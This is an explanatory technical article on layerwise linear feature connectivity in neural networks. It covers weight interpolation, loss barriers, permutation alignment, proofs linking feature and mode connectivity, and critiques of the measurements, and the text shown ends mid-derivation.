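# Layerwise linear feature connectivity: when averaging two networks' weights also averages their internal features

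## Weight averaging, loss barriers and layer features

Layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC) is a property of some pairs of trained neural networks with the same architecture. When the weights of such a pair are averaged, the resulting network's activations at every layer point in the same direction as the average of the two original networks' activations on the same input. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLFC and found it in a range of image classifiers. LLFC builds on an older and weaker property, linear mode connectivity (LMC), which concerns only how well the averaged network performs.

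### Layers, features and interpolation

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If h is the incoming vector, the layer computes

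ReLU(Wh + b)

Each row of W, with its bias, is one neuron, and that neuron's output is one entry of the resulting vector. The whole vector is the layer's *features* for that input. The numbers in Wh + b, before the ReLU, are the *pre-activations*. A layer with 512 neurons therefore produces 512 non-negative numbers for each image, and in a plain network these are the next layer's only input. The last layer usually has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, work the same way but reuse the same weights at every position in the image.

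Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses the training examples in small batches, in random order. The weights at the end of training are called a *mode*. Two training runs that use different random numbers usually end at very different modes, even when their accuracy is almost the same.

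The weights of two such networks can be written as two long vectors, A and B. For any number α between 0 and 1, the *interpolated network* has the weights αA + (1 − α)B. At α = 1 this is network A, at α = 0 it is network B, and at α = ½ it is the plain average. An average that works well would be useful because running it takes no more compute than running either original, whereas averaging the predictions of two networks means running both.

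### The barrier

Let L(A) stand for the loss of the network with weights A, or for its error rate. The barrier between A and B is the largest amount by which the loss on the line between them rises above the interpolation of the two endpoint losses:

barrier(A, B) = max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B) ]

This version comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). Suppose A misclassifies 6% of test images and B misclassifies 10%, so the reference value at the midpoint is 8%. If the averaged network has an error of 8.3%, it is 0.3 points above the reference. If it guesses at random among ten classes, its error is 90%, which is 82 points above. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier definition that subtracts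 the mean of the two endpoint errors at every α. The two definitions agree when the endpoints have equal error. With endpoints of 6% and 10%, the earlier one gives a barrier of 2 points even if the error changes linearly between them.

Two networks of similar error are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. The threshold is a matter of convention. Frankle and colleagues accepted any barrier below 2 percentage points, checked at 30 evenly spaced values of α. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the worst point usually lies near the middle of the line. Entezari and colleagues measured only the midpoint because they found that its value differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001.

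A convex function never rises above the straight line joining its values at any two points, so if a neural network's loss were convex in its weights, the barrier between any two networks would be zero. The loss is not convex, and averaging can fail badly even for tiny networks. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU neurons, with weights 1 and −1, computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| if its last layer adds the neurons' outputs. A second network, with hidden weights −1 and 1, computes the same function. Averaging the two networks makes both hidden weights zero, so the output is 0 for every x.

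Larger networks fail in the same way. Entezari and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two standard convolutional classifiers, from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The barrier was about 0.90 for both architectures, which is the error rate of random guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was about 0.99. In their experiments, adding layers raised the barrier, while making shallow networks very wide lowered it.

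Frankle and colleagues cite several groups who, by 2018, had connected independently trained vision networks by curved paths of nearly constant loss. A low barrier along a straight line is a much stronger result about the two endpoints, because researchers can adjust a curved path until it avoids regions of high loss, whereas the endpoints completely determine the straight line.

### Spawning

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that loss barriers on the straight line between two networks' weights are low mainly when the networks share an early stretch of training or when their weights are aligned afterwards.

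Frankle and colleagues studied the first case. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random augmentation (small random changes to the training images). This procedure is now called *spawning*. They then measured the barrier between the two trained copies. With k = 0, the copies share only their initial weights. That was enough for LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where the error on the line rose by less than a percentage point. For every larger network they tried, the error on the line rose to that of random guessing.

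Copies that shared enough of their early training became linearly connected. On CIFAR-10, this took the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, it took 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. These figures are based on test error. On the training images, the barriers for the two ImageNet networks were somewhat higher, and Inception-v3 did not meet the 2-point criterion at any value of k tested.

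Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made later in training stay connected only because they have less time left in which to drift apart. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but gave every copy a full-length training run, restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the shared early training, rather than the shorter remaining time, explains why the copies stay connected. Zhou and colleagues later used the same method for their CIFAR-10 pairs, copying each network after 5 of 160 passes through the training data.

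### Reordering neurons

The second route starts from networks that share nothing. It uses the symmetry from the |x| example, where the second network was the first with its two neurons swapped. In general, let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. If we replace a layer's W and b with PW and Pb, the layer's features are reordered but otherwise unchanged, because the ReLU acts on each entry separately: ReLU(PWh + Pb) = P·ReLU(Wh + b). If we then replace the next layer's matrix V with VPᵀ, the two reorderings cancel because PᵀP is the identity matrix, and everything downstream stays the same.

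This produces an enormous number of equivalent weight vectors. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put it at 10^3,498 for a fully connected network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at 10^55,109 for ResNet-50. Ordinary training doesn't favour one ordering of the neurons over another. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain that the usual random initializations treat all neurons in a layer alike, and that if the neurons are shuffled at the start, gradient-based training preserves the shuffle to the end. Which neuron ends up responding to which pattern therefore depends on the random seed, and two independent runs will almost never agree on it.

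Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the arbitrary order of hidden units accounts for the barriers. Informally, most solutions that SGD finds belong to a set of networks whose hidden units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks in the set. The formal version applies to networks above some minimum width and holds with high probability over the randomness of training.

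Entezari and colleagues' evidence was mostly indirect, because there are too many orderings of the neurons to search. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of a single network, which certainly have a barrier-free reordering. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier rose and fell together as width, depth and dataset changed. This is suggestive for shallow networks but weak support for VGG and ResNet, where both kinds of barrier stayed near their maximum and the search algorithm could not lower either. They also proved a limited version of the claim, for networks with one wide hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

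### Two ways to match neurons

*Git Re-Basin* supplied practical methods for finding a good reordering, a step known as *permutation alignment*. Two of them matter for LLFC.

*Activation matching* runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs up neurons that respond alike. Let H_A and H_B hold the features of one layer in the two networks, with one column per input. The method looks for the permutation matrix P that minimizes

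‖H_A − P·H_B‖²

which is the sum of squared differences over all neurons and inputs. This is a linear assignment problem, the same kind as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly, and each layer can be handled on its own.

*Weight matching* needs no data. It minimizes

‖A − π(B)‖²

where π(B) stands for B after a reordering of the neurons in all its hidden layers. Reordering does not change the length of B, so this amounts to making the dot product of A and π(B) as large as possible. Here the layers interact: moving a neuron shifts a row in its own layer's matrix and a column in the next one. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-hard once there are more than two weight matrices. Their algorithm settles for an approximation. It holds every layer but one fixed, solves the assignment problem for that layer,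 moves on to another, and repeats until nothing improves, which takes between seconds and a few minutes.

Neither objective includes the loss, so it isn't obvious why optimizing either one should lower the barrier. The conditions behind LLFC later offered an explanation. A third method in *Git Re-Basin* learns a permutation that gives the midpoint network a low loss. It gave slightly better results but needed much more computation.

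With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues brought the barrier to zero for fully connected networks on MNIST. They were also the first to do so for independently trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, but only after making the networks many times wider than normal. At standard width, a barrier remained. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier by 67%. The remaining barriers do not refute the conjecture, since the algorithm may have missed a better permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a set of weights, unlike any that SGD finds, for which no permutation gives a barrier-free line. LMC after alignment therefore depends on how the networks are trained, and is not guaranteed by their architecture alone.

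Kiss and colleagues report that the original ResNet result also depended on a particular kind of normalization layer, and that later work extended it to networks with the more common batch normalization, to networks with no normalization and, in 2025, to transformers. The transformer extension used a wider class of symmetries than permutations. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing evidence supports only a pairwise form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks has its own suitable reordering. In a stronger form, one reordering of each network would work for all its partners at once. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, describe very wide networks that connect without reordering, provided one also rescales their output scores.

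### Inside the interpolated network

To compare features one needs a measure for vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of length, and 0 when they are at right angles. Features after a ReLU have no negative entries, so their cosine similarity cannot fall below 0, and quite different vectors can have a high similarity. For example, the similarity of (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 0.8. A high value therefore means little without the value for an ordinary pair of networks to compare it with.

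Low loss also doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. A network's *mechanism* is the set of input properties it relies on, which can be identified by changing those properties and observing how its output responds. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two classifiers, one that identifies an object by its shape and another that uses the background. The two can be equally accurate until the backgrounds are randomized.

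The barrier has the same limitation, because it compares only averages over a whole dataset. One hidden layer of 512 neurons produces more than five million numbers on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, and one can infer very little about them from a flat loss along the line. The interpolated network might blend what the two originals compute, or it might compute something different from both and still get the labels right. Research on LMC had mostly looked at the final loss and accuracy. Zhou and colleagues asked what happens to each layer's features when one interpolates the weights of two trained networks.

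## What layerwise linear feature connectivity says and what it implies

Zhou and colleagues answered with an equation that relates the interpolated network's features to the average of the two original networks' features.

### The definition

Write f^(ℓ)(A) for the features of network A at layer ℓ. The symbol stands for a whole table of numbers, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input in some chosen dataset. Two networks A and B with L layers satisfy LLFC on that dataset if, for every layer ℓ from 1 to L and every α between 0 and 1, there is a number c > 0 such that

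c · f^(ℓ)(αA + (1 − α)B) = α f^(ℓ)(A) + (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(B)

The left side is the interpolated network's features multiplied by the scale factor c, and the right side is the averaged features. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and for some image its features are (2, 0, 4) in A and (4, 0, 2) in B. At α = ½ the averaged features are (3, 0, 3). If the interpolated network produces (2, 0, 2), the equation holds for this image with c = 1.5. If it produces (3, 0, 2.5), no value of c satisfies the equation, although the cosine similarity is still 0.996. Trained networks never satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how close the cosine similarity is to 1.

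Because c comes after "every layer" and "every α" in the definition, it can depend on both. It can be 1.1 at one layer and 1.3 at the next, and it can change along the line. It must be the same for every image, because a single equation covers all the columns of the table. The cosine test is looser in this respect, because Zhou and colleagues compute the cosine for each image separately, and it would equal 1 even if every image needed its own c.

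For a single input, the features of A and B can be pictured as two arrows from the origin with a flat wedge between them. Under LLFC, the interpolated network's features stay inside that wedge, and α determines their direction. If c is always 1, the features move along the straight segment from B's arrow to A's as α goes from 0 to 1. Otherwise they can move off the segment while staying in the wedge. This is a severe restriction on a layer with 512 neurons, because almost every direction lies outside any given wedge.

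LLFC does not require A and B to have similar features. If the features are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, LLFC at the midpoint only requires the interpolated network to activate both neurons equally. The definition also doesn't involve labels, loss or accuracy, though it does include layer L, where the "features" are the class scores.

The two networks that compute |x| violate the condition. On the input 1, the first has hidden features (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), so the averaged features are (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint network has hidden weights of zero and features (0, 0), and no multiple of (0, 0) equals (0.5, 0.5).

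### Versions without the scale factor

Zhou and colleagues proved that if a pair of networks meets two conditions, the equation holds with c = 1. Real networks meet those conditions only approximately, and they attribute the need for c to errors that build up from layer to layer. They included c because a scale factor described the measured discrepancy much better than alternatives such as an added error term. In most of their measurements, c was close to 1.

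Later papers do not all use the same definition. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, leave out c and require the interpolated network's features to equal the averaged features for every input, layer and α. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, keep the original version, writing "proportional to" in place of c, and give the near-equal version a separate name. A pair of networks that satisfies the exact version also satisfies the original one, but not the other way round. The choice of definition greatly affects what LLFC implies about the loss, but not what it implies about the error rate.

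### From features to error

Zhou and colleagues' Lemma 1 connects LLFC to LMC. If A and B each misclassify at most a fraction ε of the dataset and satisfy LLFC on it, then the interpolated network misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε for every α.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Take an input that both networks classify correctly. In each network, the right class has a higher score than any other class k. Multiply A's inequality by α and B's by 1 − α, and add them. The averaged score of the right class is then higher than the averaged score of k, so the averaged scores also pick the right class.

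2. By LLFC at layer L, the interpolated network's scores are the averaged scores divided by c. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the interpolated network picks the right class too.

3. The interpolated network can therefore be wrong only on inputs that at least one of the original networks gets wrong. These make up at most ε + ε = 2ε of the dataset.

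The proof uses LLFC only at the last layer. Zhou and colleagues leave c out of step 2 and treat the scores as equal, which doesn't affect the conclusion because c is positive. The proof would still hold if c were positive but different for each input.

The factor of 2 is a weakness of the bound, and a small example shows that it can't be improved in general. Take two single-layer classifiers and two inputs, both of which belong to class 1. Classifier A gives the first input the scores (1, 0), which is right by a small margin, and the second input the scores (0, 3), which is wrong by a large one. Classifier B does the reverse. Scores in a single-layer network are linear in the weights, so averaging the weights averages the scores, and LLFC holds with c = 1. At the midpoint both inputs get the scores (0.5, 1.5), which are wrong, so averaging two networks with 50% error produces one with 100%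 error. Adding inputs that both classifiers get right makes ε smaller but preserves the doubling.

Zhou and colleagues report the test errors of three pairs they made by spawning. The table applies the lemma's reasoning to these pairs, using the sum of the two errors as the bound. The last column subtracts the mean of the two errors from this bound, following Frankle and colleagues' definition of the barrier.

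| Pair | Error of A | Error of B | Guaranteed maximum on the line | Largest barrier allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.90% | 1.77% | 3.67% | 1.8 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87% | 7.10% | 13.97% | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.69% | 8.58% | 17.27% | 8.6 points |

Based on the lemma alone, only the MNIST pair would count as linearly mode connected under Frankle and colleagues' 2-point threshold. For VGG-16, the error halfway between two networks with 7% error each could still be 14%, and few people would call that a flat path. The lemma guarantees nothing once both networks are wrong half the time.

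The bound is tighter if the two networks misclassify the same inputs, because step 3 counts the inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. If the other VGG-16 also misclassifies every image that the better one gets wrong, the bound falls from 13.97% to 7.10%. Zhou and colleagues' lemma does not take this overlap into account.

The lemma also assumes that the equation holds exactly, which measurements can't confirm. Suppose instead that the scaled scores of the interpolated network differ from the averaged scores by up to δ for each class. The two then agree on the label wherever the best averaged score leads the runner-up by more than 2δ, and may disagree elsewhere. We can't tell from a high average cosine at the last layer how many inputs lack that margin. Zhou and colleagues leave an approximate version of their definition and theorems to future work.

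### From features to loss

Under stronger assumptions, the loss has a bound without the factor of 2. In their 2024 paper on fine-tuned networks, Zhou and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, A and B have equal loss, and LLFC holds exactly, then no point on the line between A and B has a higher loss than the endpoints.

Convexity here refers to the loss as a function of the scores, not the weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in this sense. It is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, where each class's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

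Let s_A and s_B be the two networks' scores for an input whose right class is y, and let ℓ(s, y) be the loss on that input. With c = 1, the interpolated network's scores are αs_A + (1 − α)s_B, and convexity gives

ℓ(αs_A + (1 − α)s_B, y) ≤ α ℓ(s_A, y) + (1 − α) ℓ(s_B, y)

Averaging over the dataset turns this into

L(αA + (1 − α)B) ≤ αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)

The right side is the reference value in Entezari and colleagues' definition of the barrier, so the barrier is zero. The theorem assumes equal endpoint losses, but this last inequality holds without that assumption, which is needed only to conclude that the loss never exceeds that of either endpoint.

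The theorem holds in the two-input example even though the error doubles. Each classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.31 on the input it gets right and 3.05 on the other, for a mean of 1.68. At the midpoint, the loss is 1.31 on both inputs. Averaging replaces one confident mistake with two mild ones, which lowers the loss but raises the error. So even when LLFC holds perfectly, a flat or falling loss doesn't guarantee a flat error rate.

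The proof fails if c is not 1. Suppose two networks both give the scores (4, 0) to every input, and the first class is always right. Their loss is 0.018 and their error is zero. If c = 4, the interpolated network's scores are (1, 0). It still makes no errors, but its loss is 0.313, about 17 times as high. A value of c below 1 makes the scores larger, so wrong predictions become more confident and their loss rises. If both networks give an input the scores (0, 4) and the first class is right, their loss on that input is 4.02. With c = ½, the interpolated network's scores are (0, 8) and its loss is 8.00.

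In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) make the same point about very wide networks: multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes the cross-entropy but not the predicted labels. The original definition uses one c for all inputs at a given α, so multiplying the interpolated network's scores by c restores exact equality at the last layer. The loss theorem then applies to the rescaled network. If each input needed its own c, no single multiplier would work for all of them.

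### Is it stronger than linear mode connectivity?

Zhou and colleagues describe LLFC as "a strictly stronger property than LMC". Read literally, this means that every pair of networks with LLFC also has LMC, but some pairs with LMC lack LLFC.

The first claim requires both networks to have small errors, as Zhou and colleagues note. The two single-layer classifiers show that the claim is false without this condition, since they satisfy LLFC exactly and have equal error but are separated by an error barrier of 50 points. Zhou, Chen and colleagues also report LLFC without LMC in trained networks, for pairs fine-tuned on different tasks.

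The second claim means that LMC does not imply LLFC, and a network small enough to check by hand confirms it. The network has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron has an outgoing weight of 0 in both A and B, so it never affects the output. Its input weight is 1 in A and −1 in B. The second neuron's input and outgoing weights are both 1 in both networks.

For input 1, the first neuron's feature is 1 in A and 0 in B, so its average is 0.5. In the midpoint network, the neuron's input weight is 0, so its feature is also 0. The second neuron's feature is 1 in all three networks. The averaged features are therefore (0.5, 1), while the midpoint network's features are (0, 1). These vectors are not proportional, and their cosine similarity is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. LLFC therefore fails, but LMC still holds perfectly because the output is the same at every α for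 every input, which makes the barrier zero for every loss function.

Adding more unused neurons of the same kind lowers the cosine toward 0. With m of them, it is 1/√(1 + m/4), which is 0.5 for 12 neurons and 0.2 for 96. At the output layer, LLFC holds with c = 1 in all these cases.

Unused neurons are only the simplest case. The output depends on the last hidden layer only through the scores that the final weight matrix computes from it. Zhou and colleagues' fully connected networks have 512 neurons in that layer and 10 classes, so a feature vector can change in at least 502 independent directions without altering any score. Differences between the interpolated and the averaged features along those directions cannot affect the loss or the error. Ito and colleagues' wide networks may be an example of LMC without LLFC in trained networks, since they have small error barriers but appear to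 follow a different rule for combining features.

Some researchers nevertheless treat it as established that LMC implies LLFC. Zhou, Chen and colleagues write that two networks with LMC "also approximately satisfy LLFC", which summarizes the 2023 experiments but is not a theorem. Chen and colleagues build a proof on the implication. Their Proposition 3.2 states that if two networks are linearly mode connected after a reordering of neurons, an invertible transformation carries each layer's features in one network to functionally equivalent features in the other. The proof starts from two networks that satisfy LMC, but its first equation is the exact version of LLFC. That equation doesn't follow from the definition of LMC, and the two-neuron network violates it. So the proof applies at most to networks that satisfy exact LLFC.

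Such a counterexample is less likely in practice when both networks were spawned from one network than when they were trained from separate random starting points. As long as a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the loss does not depend on its input weights, so gradient descent does not change them. Two spawned copies would therefore keep the same input weights for an unused neuron, and it would have the same feature in both. In networks trained separately, unused neurons would keep unrelated input weights, so their features would differ unless permutation alignment happened to pair neurons that respond alike.

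## Measurements on pairs of trained networks

LMC does not imply LLFC, so finding out whether networks with LMC usually also have LLFC requires measurement. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of linearly mode connected image classifiers, interpolated their weights, and compared features layer by layer on test images.

### The cosine test

For each test image x and layer ℓ, they computed two vectors: the interpolated network's features, and the average of the features that A and B produce separately. They then measured the angle between the two vectors with

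1 − cos[ f^(ℓ)(αA + (1 − α)B; x), α f^(ℓ)(A; x) + (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(B; x) ]

We call this number the *interpolation gap*. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, as LLFC requires, and 1 when they are at right angles. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over the test set at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with error bars showing the standard deviation across images.

Testing three values of α can reveal departures from LLFC that testing only the midpoint would miss. If the interpolated network's features pointed in the midpoint direction for every α, the gap would be 0 at α = 0.5 but not at the other two values. The rule that Ito and colleagues propose for very wide networks also matches LLFC's direction only at the midpoint.

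A small gap can still mean a sizeable difference. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the interpolated vector has a component perpendicular to the averaged features that is about 14% of the vector's length. At a gap of 0.001, that component is still 4.5% of the length.

### The pairs

| Network | Images | How the pair became connected |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST | Spawning at initialization |
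| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Spawning after 5 of 160 epochs |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Spawning after 5 of 160 epochs |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet | Spawning after 14 of 90 epochs |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Activation matching, weight matching or a learned permutation |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider | CIFAR-10 | Weight matching |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The wide ResNet-20 follows Ainsworth and colleagues' recipe because alignment leaves a barrier at the standard width. It also uses layer normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from a single image, instead of batch normalization, which uses statistics from a whole batch.

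Activation matching directly selects for feature agreement, so it provides less independent evidence than weight matching and the learned permutation, which do not compare features. Zhou and colleagues found small interpolation gaps with all three alignment methods.

### Results and baselines

Zhou and colleagues describe the interpolation gap as close to 0 across layers, architectures, datasets and values of α. They present the measurements in charts but give no numbers in the text. The error bars are small, so the low averages do not come from a mixture of images with very small and very large gaps.

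The gap would be small for a trivial reason if A and B had nearly identical features. To check this, Zhou and colleagues also measured the *A–B gap*, which is 1 minus the cosine between A's and B's features on the same image. This gap was not close to 0, so the networks in each pair do have different features.

An interpolation gap far below the A–B gap is weaker evidence for LLFC than it looks, because the averaged features lie between A's and B's, and any vector near either of them is also fairly close to their average. For example, if A's and B's features have equal length and the midpoint network reproduces A's features without blending in any of B's, the interpolation gap is still only 25% to 29% of the A–B gap.

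In the first layer, even unrelated networks can appear to satisfy LLFC. Both networks receive the same image, so the interpolated network's pre-activations are exactly the average of A's and B's, and any discrepancy in the features comes from the ReLU. If the pre-activations in A and B are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, then in a large layer the A–B gap is about 0.68, while the interpolation gap at the midpoint is only 0.07. Deeper layers are a better test because their inputs differ between the two networks.

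Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured the midpoint gap for unconnected networks, using independently trained pairs that they had not aligned. The gap for connected pairs was negligible by comparison. This is their strongest evidence, because it shows that averaging two trained networks of the same architecture does not always give such small gaps.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only for ResNet-20, at standard width and at 32 times that width, and only in the last four residual blocks and the output layer. They report no such baseline for the fully connected networks, VGG-16 or ResNet-50, or for any early layer. They did use unconnected pairs of fully connected networks and of VGG-16 networks to check one of the conditions behind LLFC, but that is a different measurement. The baseline may also depend on how the networks were trained, since Ito and colleagues later found midpoint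 cosines close to 1 at the last layer of unaligned ResNet-20 networks, also at 32 times the standard width.

### The length of the features

The cosine ignores length, so Zhou and colleagues measured it separately. Let u be the interpolated network's features for an image and v the averaged features. Their coefficient is

coef = u·v / ‖v‖²

The coefficient is the length of u's projection onto v, divided by the length of v. Under exact LLFC, cu = v, so the coefficient equals 1/c. For example, if v = (3, 0, 3) and u = (2, 0, 2), then c = 1.5 and the coefficient is 12/18, or about 0.67.

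When the directions differ, the coefficient does not correspond to any valid c. For example, if u = (3, 0, 2.5), the coefficient is 0.92, but no multiple of u equals v. The coefficient therefore has to be read together with the cosine.

Zhou and colleagues report that the average coefficient was close to 1 "in most cases", but they don't say where it wasn't. The coefficient adds to the cosine result because, for unrelated networks, the lengths of the features tend to stop matching sooner than their directions do. In the bell-curve example, the coefficient is 0.81 after one layer, while the cosine is still 0.93. The features shrink because the ReLU of the average of two numbers is never larger than the average of their ReLUs. The interpolated network's first-layer features therefore can't exceed the averaged features in any entry, and they are smaller wherever a neuron's pre-activation is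 positive in one network and negative in the other.

The spread of the coefficient across images also matters, because LLFC requires the same c for every image. The coefficient could average close to 1 but be 0.8 for some images and 1.2 for others, which would violate the definition even if every cosine were exactly 1.

### Which layers are the exceptions?

Zhou and colleagues claim that LLFC holds in "nearly all the layers" of connected networks, but they do not identify the remaining layers or give a threshold for failure.

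The main-text charts omit the first convolutional layer in each of VGG-16's five groups, the first block in each of ResNet-20's three groups, and the first six blocks of ResNet-50, so they don't show whether the property holds at every layer. The appendix covers all of these, and its summary lists no exceptions. But the summary describes the interpolation gaps only as close to 0 compared with the A–B gaps, which is a lenient standard, especially near the input.

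In the residual networks, each measured "layer" except the output layer is a block of two or three convolutional layers that adds its input to its output. Zhou and colleagues therefore give 10 measurements for the 20 layers of ResNet-20 and 17 for the 50 layers of ResNet-50. Since a block's output includes its input, a discrepancy that arises inside the block may look smaller at its end.

The importance of an exception depends on the layer where it occurs. If LLFC failed at the output layer, the error bound that links it to LMC would lose its basis. If it failed in a hidden layer, the averaged network would not blend the two originals' features there, but later layers may still be unaffected, as the example with unused neurons shows.

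### How far the evidence reaches

In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues state that LLFC "always co-occurs with LMC in practice". Their evidence covers eleven combinations of network, dataset and connection method, six of which are alignments of the same small fully connected architecture. Each chart shows one pair of networks. The error bars show variation between test images, so they don't measure how much the gaps would change if the networks were retrained.

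Zhou and colleagues used VGG-16 only in the spawning experiments because alignment did not connect it. This fits their question of whether connected networks have connected features. But an aligned VGG-16 pair would have been a useful test of the opposite case, in which the loss barrier remains after the neurons have been matched as well as possible. If its features had still interpolated well in most layers, feature connectivity would depend less on loss connectivity than it seems to. Wider networks might also have given them a connected pair, since Ito and colleagues report that weight matching works for VGG-16 at only four times the standard width.

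Zhou and colleagues tested only image classification, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their deepest network was ResNet-50, and they had only one connected pair of that network, produced by spawning.

The measurements also can't establish that LLFC causes LMC, or the reverse, because spawning and alignment could produce both. Spawned networks start their separate runs from the same weights, and weight matching explicitly reduces the distance between two weight vectors. If two networks end up close enough that their features change almost linearly along the line between them, the averaged network will blend their features, and its loss will usually be low. Zhou and colleagues found that the weights and features of connected pairs often differ significantly, so the pairs are not near-copies. This makes a common cause a less trivial explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

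Zhou and colleagues compared only pairs with almost no barrier and pairs whose barrier they had not tried to remove. A more informative experiment would vary the amount of shared training in small steps and measure both the barrier and the interpolation gap at each step. If the two fell together, the case that they are closely related would be much stronger. The paper's main argument for a mechanism is instead a theorem that derives LLFC from two conditions on the weights and activations.

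### Transformers trained from scratch

Zhou and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In the comments on their LessWrong forum post about the paper, the person answering questions was not sure that LLFC would hold in vision transformers but thought it was worth testing.

No measurements of this kind appear to have been published yet for transformers trained separately from scratch. Research on connecting them has focused on the loss instead. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines connectivity by the loss barrier between networks after function-preserving changes to their weights. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) aligns publicly available vision transformers and language models from different training runs. It reports loss barriers, ImageNet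 accuracy at steps of 0.1 in α, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

Aligning transformers takes more than reordering neurons. In an attention layer, the network multiplies each position's vector by one matrix to get a *query* and by another to get a *key*. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one position draws on another. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, explain that one can transform all the queries by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys without changing the dot products or the network's function.

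This freedom depends on how the network represents word order. Rotary positional encoding, now common in language models, inserts a rotation between query and key that depends on the distance between their positions. Transformations of the queries and keys still cancel only if they are compatible with all these rotations. For an attention head with 64-dimensional queries, this reduces the free numbers in the query–key transformation from 4,096 to 64. Tran and colleagues find that whether LMC is present depends crucially on the positional encoding. They too define connectivity by the loss barrier.

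These symmetries matter for testing LLFC because two transformers can compute the same function while their queries differ by an arbitrary invertible matrix. Comparing unaligned queries would then give a large interpolation gap that reflects only the choice of coordinates. After suitable alignment, one could apply the cosine test as for image classifiers.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) comes closer to the fine-tuning setting. It starts from pretrained transformers and replaces one or all of their feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router chooses among several parallel subnetworks for each input. For each configuration, it fine-tunes three versions with independently initialized replacements, aligns them and interpolates between every pair. LMC appeared in every configuration, with 2 to 16 experts. But the remaining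 parts of the networks came from shared pretraining, so the result may not extend to transformers that share no pretraining. The test also again measures the loss along the line rather than the features.

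## Two conditions that produce feature connectivity

Zhou and colleagues proved that LLFC holds with c = 1 if every layer satisfies two conditions, *commutativity* and *weak additivity for ReLU activations*. Commutativity concerns multiplication by the weight matrix, and weak additivity concerns the ReLU that follows.

### The missing term

Take one layer of the two networks. Let W_A and W_B be its weight matrices, and let H_A and H_B be the features it receives from the layer below in each network. Suppose LLFC with c = 1 has held so far, so that in the interpolated network this layer receives the averaged features αH_A + (1 − α)H_B. Multiplying them by the interpolated weights gives

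[αW_A + (1 − α)W_B] [αH_A + (1 − α)H_B] = α²W_A H_A + (1 − α)²W_B H_B + α(1 − α)(W_A H_B + W_B H_A)

For the features to go on interpolating, the result should be the average of what the two networks compute, αW_A H_A + (1 − α)W_B H_B. Since α − α² and (1 − α) − (1 − α)² both equal α(1 − α), the average exceeds the actual result by

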